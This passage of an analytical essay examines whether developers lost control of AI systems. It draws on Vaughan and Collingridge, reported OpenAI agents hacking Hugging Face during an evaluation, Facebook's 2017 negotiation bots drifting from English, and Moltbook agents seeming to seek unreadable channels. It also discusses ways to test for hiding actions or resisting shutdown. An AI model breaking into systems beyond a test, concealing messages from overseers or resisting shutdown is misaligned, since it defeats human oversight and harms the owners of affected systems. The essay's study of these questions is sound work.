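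This happened without anyone having to hide anything. Senior administrators relied on the project engineers' own analyses. The formal review before each launch was meant to be adversarial, but it passed the engineers' conclusions upwards. The safety staff depended on NASA for their funding and could not run independent tests. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. NASA halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it put the schedule ahead of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

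Vaughan explains why people fail to act on warnings they already have, while David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, was concerned with what they can know. As quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, his dilemma is that people can control a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the usual reason is that many effects become visible only after people have deployed a technology widely and built other things around it.

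To preserve control, Collingridge recommended searching continually for errors, choosing technologies that are easy to correct, and keeping alternatives available. He also favoured designs whose performance suffers little when somebody makes a mistake. A developer who saves every version of a model follows part of this advice, because being able to restore an earlier version makes it easier to change course.

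Normalisation of deviance fits some of the events in OpenAI's case. Staff let a suspicious run continue in June, and evaluations resumed soon after the repair in July, much as a shuttle flew again. But in Vaughan's account, an organisation grows used to an anomaly by judging it repeatedly, and this episode lasted only weeks. If the staff on call in June had never heard about the message board seen in May, they could not have grown used to it, and structural secrecy would be the better explanation. Records of what each group knew could show which explanation is right.

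Collingridge's dilemma does little to excuse OpenAI, because the company had useful information while control was still easy. Control did become harder, going from stopping one run in May to searching for a model's derivatives at the end of July.

The dilemma fits Facebook's 2018 ranking change better. Staff could set the points however they liked at the start, but they could not have learned from a trial how political parties would respond, and by the time they knew, the parties had changed what they posted. Yet dropping the angry reaction from the ranking did not reduce activity as the company had feared. Normalisation explains less here because Facebook's researchers kept describing the effects as harmful. The company's reluctance to lose interactions is closer to what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which schedules and budgets shape technical decisions.

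### The chatbots Facebook was said to have shut down

The opposite mistake is to think control has been lost when it has not. In the summer of 2017, for example, newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm because they had invented their own language.

In the bargaining experiment behind the story, described in *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave two agents one set of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) to divide by exchanging messages. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, adding up to 10 points. If the agents reported different deals, both scored zero.

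The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding an agent for the points it won in negotiations with another agent. When both agents learned this way, their messages drifted away from human language.

The agents drifted from English through a feedback loop, because each learned from the other's messages. If repeating a word happened to help, training could strengthen both the habit in one agent and the response to it in the other. The score depended only on the deal, so nothing rewarded them for keeping to English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates "i i can i i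 i everything else" as an offer in which the speaker takes three items and leaves the rest.

Lewis and colleagues changed the training so that only one agent learned. Its partner was a fixed model trained on human negotiations, which could not drift along with the learner. They also trained the learner on the human examples for one round after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The new agent averaged 7.1 points to the fixed one's 4.2. Its language remained slightly less typical of people by one statistical measure, though the researchers noted that this might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. All their models could converse with humans.

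Facebook described the work in a blog post on 14 June and a paper two days later. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) traces the press coverage that followed. On 14 July the website Co.Design published an article about machines inventing languages, which included an odd-looking exchange between the two agents. The article correctly reported that Facebook had chosen to make the agents use plain English. Later that month Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued in public about the dangers of AI. On 29 July the website Inquisitr combined the exchange with talk of the Terminator films. Tech Times picked up the story the next day, and a news agency distributed it to many Indian outlets.

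The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that by 1 August the Sun was asking whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". Ryan Lowe, a researcher it interviewed, called invented codes of this kind a very general phenomenon among agents that work together and "nothing to be concerned about".

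Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project had not been shut down. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots did not use English properly and used established techniques to correct them. A Facebook spokesperson gave much the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*. In a post reproduced in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), Batra objected that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as "unplugging" an AI.

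The newspapers were therefore right that Facebook had stopped something, but invented the motive. The paper, published six weeks before the panic, supports the researchers' account, since it mentions the drift in one sentence and describes the remedy as a routine part of the method. The agents did something their developers had not intended, but the developers saw it in the output and fixed it with an ordinary correction, so Facebook did not lose control in the narrow sense.

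Similar headlines appeared in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to ask for channels where people could not read their messages. Kahn points out that these agents' weights were fixed, so they were not learning from the conversations. One investigator linked two of the three most widely shared screenshots to people marketing messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

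### Which failures reach the record

The table includes only failures that somebody noticed and published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 learning systems go wrong. In 50 the fault is obvious, and the developers find all of these within a week. In the other 50 it is subtle, and they find only 10, after about a year. A historian who collected the 60 known cases would wrongly conclude that five-sixths of faults are obvious and that developers usually notice them within a week, because the other 40 subtle faults are still undiscovered. For the same reason, any typical delay calculated from the table is probably too short.

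The record also leaves out most successes, because hardly anybody publishes an account of an adaptive controller that runs for 20 years without trouble, or of a bad update that a tester stopped. Readers therefore cannot use the table to estimate how often self-modifying systems go wrong or how often oversight works. Estimating those rates would require developers to publish the number of systems or runs they examined as well as the number that failed, as Anthropic did for its evaluations.

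Companies decide much of what outsiders can examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out all three earlier warnings. Readers depend largely on OpenAI's account of how its staff interpreted those warnings.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that, two months after the breach became public, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for reporting them. If OpenAI now publishes more incidents each month, the increase may reflect a change in reporting rather than in how its systems behave. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent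 researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Consistent logs would at least make monthly incident counts comparable.

### Ordinary debugging or loss of control

Sceptics think "loss of control" is a dramatic name for engineers finding and fixing faults. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport blames OpenAI's sloppiness, since systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to break into servers. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Haggstrom's *Going rogue*, likewise blames the people who designed the test.

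Others object to the vocabulary. ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, reports Heidy Khlaaf's argument that terms such as "rogue" and "loss of control" falsely attribute agency to a machine. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, adds that such language lets companies avoid responsibility. An expert cited in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* notes that companies have an incentive to present their models as extraordinarily capable, and wants people to separate the technical evidence from the marketing.

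These are good objections to the word "rogue", but they are weaker against the narrow sense of loss of control, which doesn't require any claim about what a machine wants. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes a related distinction between active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Someone who blames OpenAI's sloppiness is close to describing passive loss.

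Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, takes a middle position. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that companies had done it for years. He thinks the models have changed and are now powerful enough for a failed evaluation to reach real systems. If he is right, ordinary debugging has become more dangerous even where developers do it as well as before.

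Developers can use the results of a repair to help tell an ordinary bug from a loss of control. If the fault is a bug, they can say what caused it, and a repair that works on fresh cases should keep working. If they have lost control, repairs will fail, or the trouble will return in another form as the system keeps changing. Facebook's chatbots clearly had an ordinary bug. Ofria's organisms did not fit that description, at least for a time, because his first repair failed. The goblins are harder to classify, because OpenAI's repair may simply have come too late for GPT-5.5.

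Developers could test why a fault returned after a repair by freezing one copy of the repaired system, letting another continue learning, and giving both the same new tasks at intervals. If the fault keeps returning only in the copy that is still learning, continued learning is undoing the repair. If it returns in both, the repair was never good enough.

Showing that a system is evading its developers takes different evidence from showing that it misbehaved. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as OpenAI's did, and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to avoid human control. It asks whether the model would have hidden what it did, or resisted being turned off if a shutdown would have kept it from getting a good score. Researchers can test for such behaviour in a closed simulation by giving a model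 a task and a credible warning of shutdown, then recording what it does.
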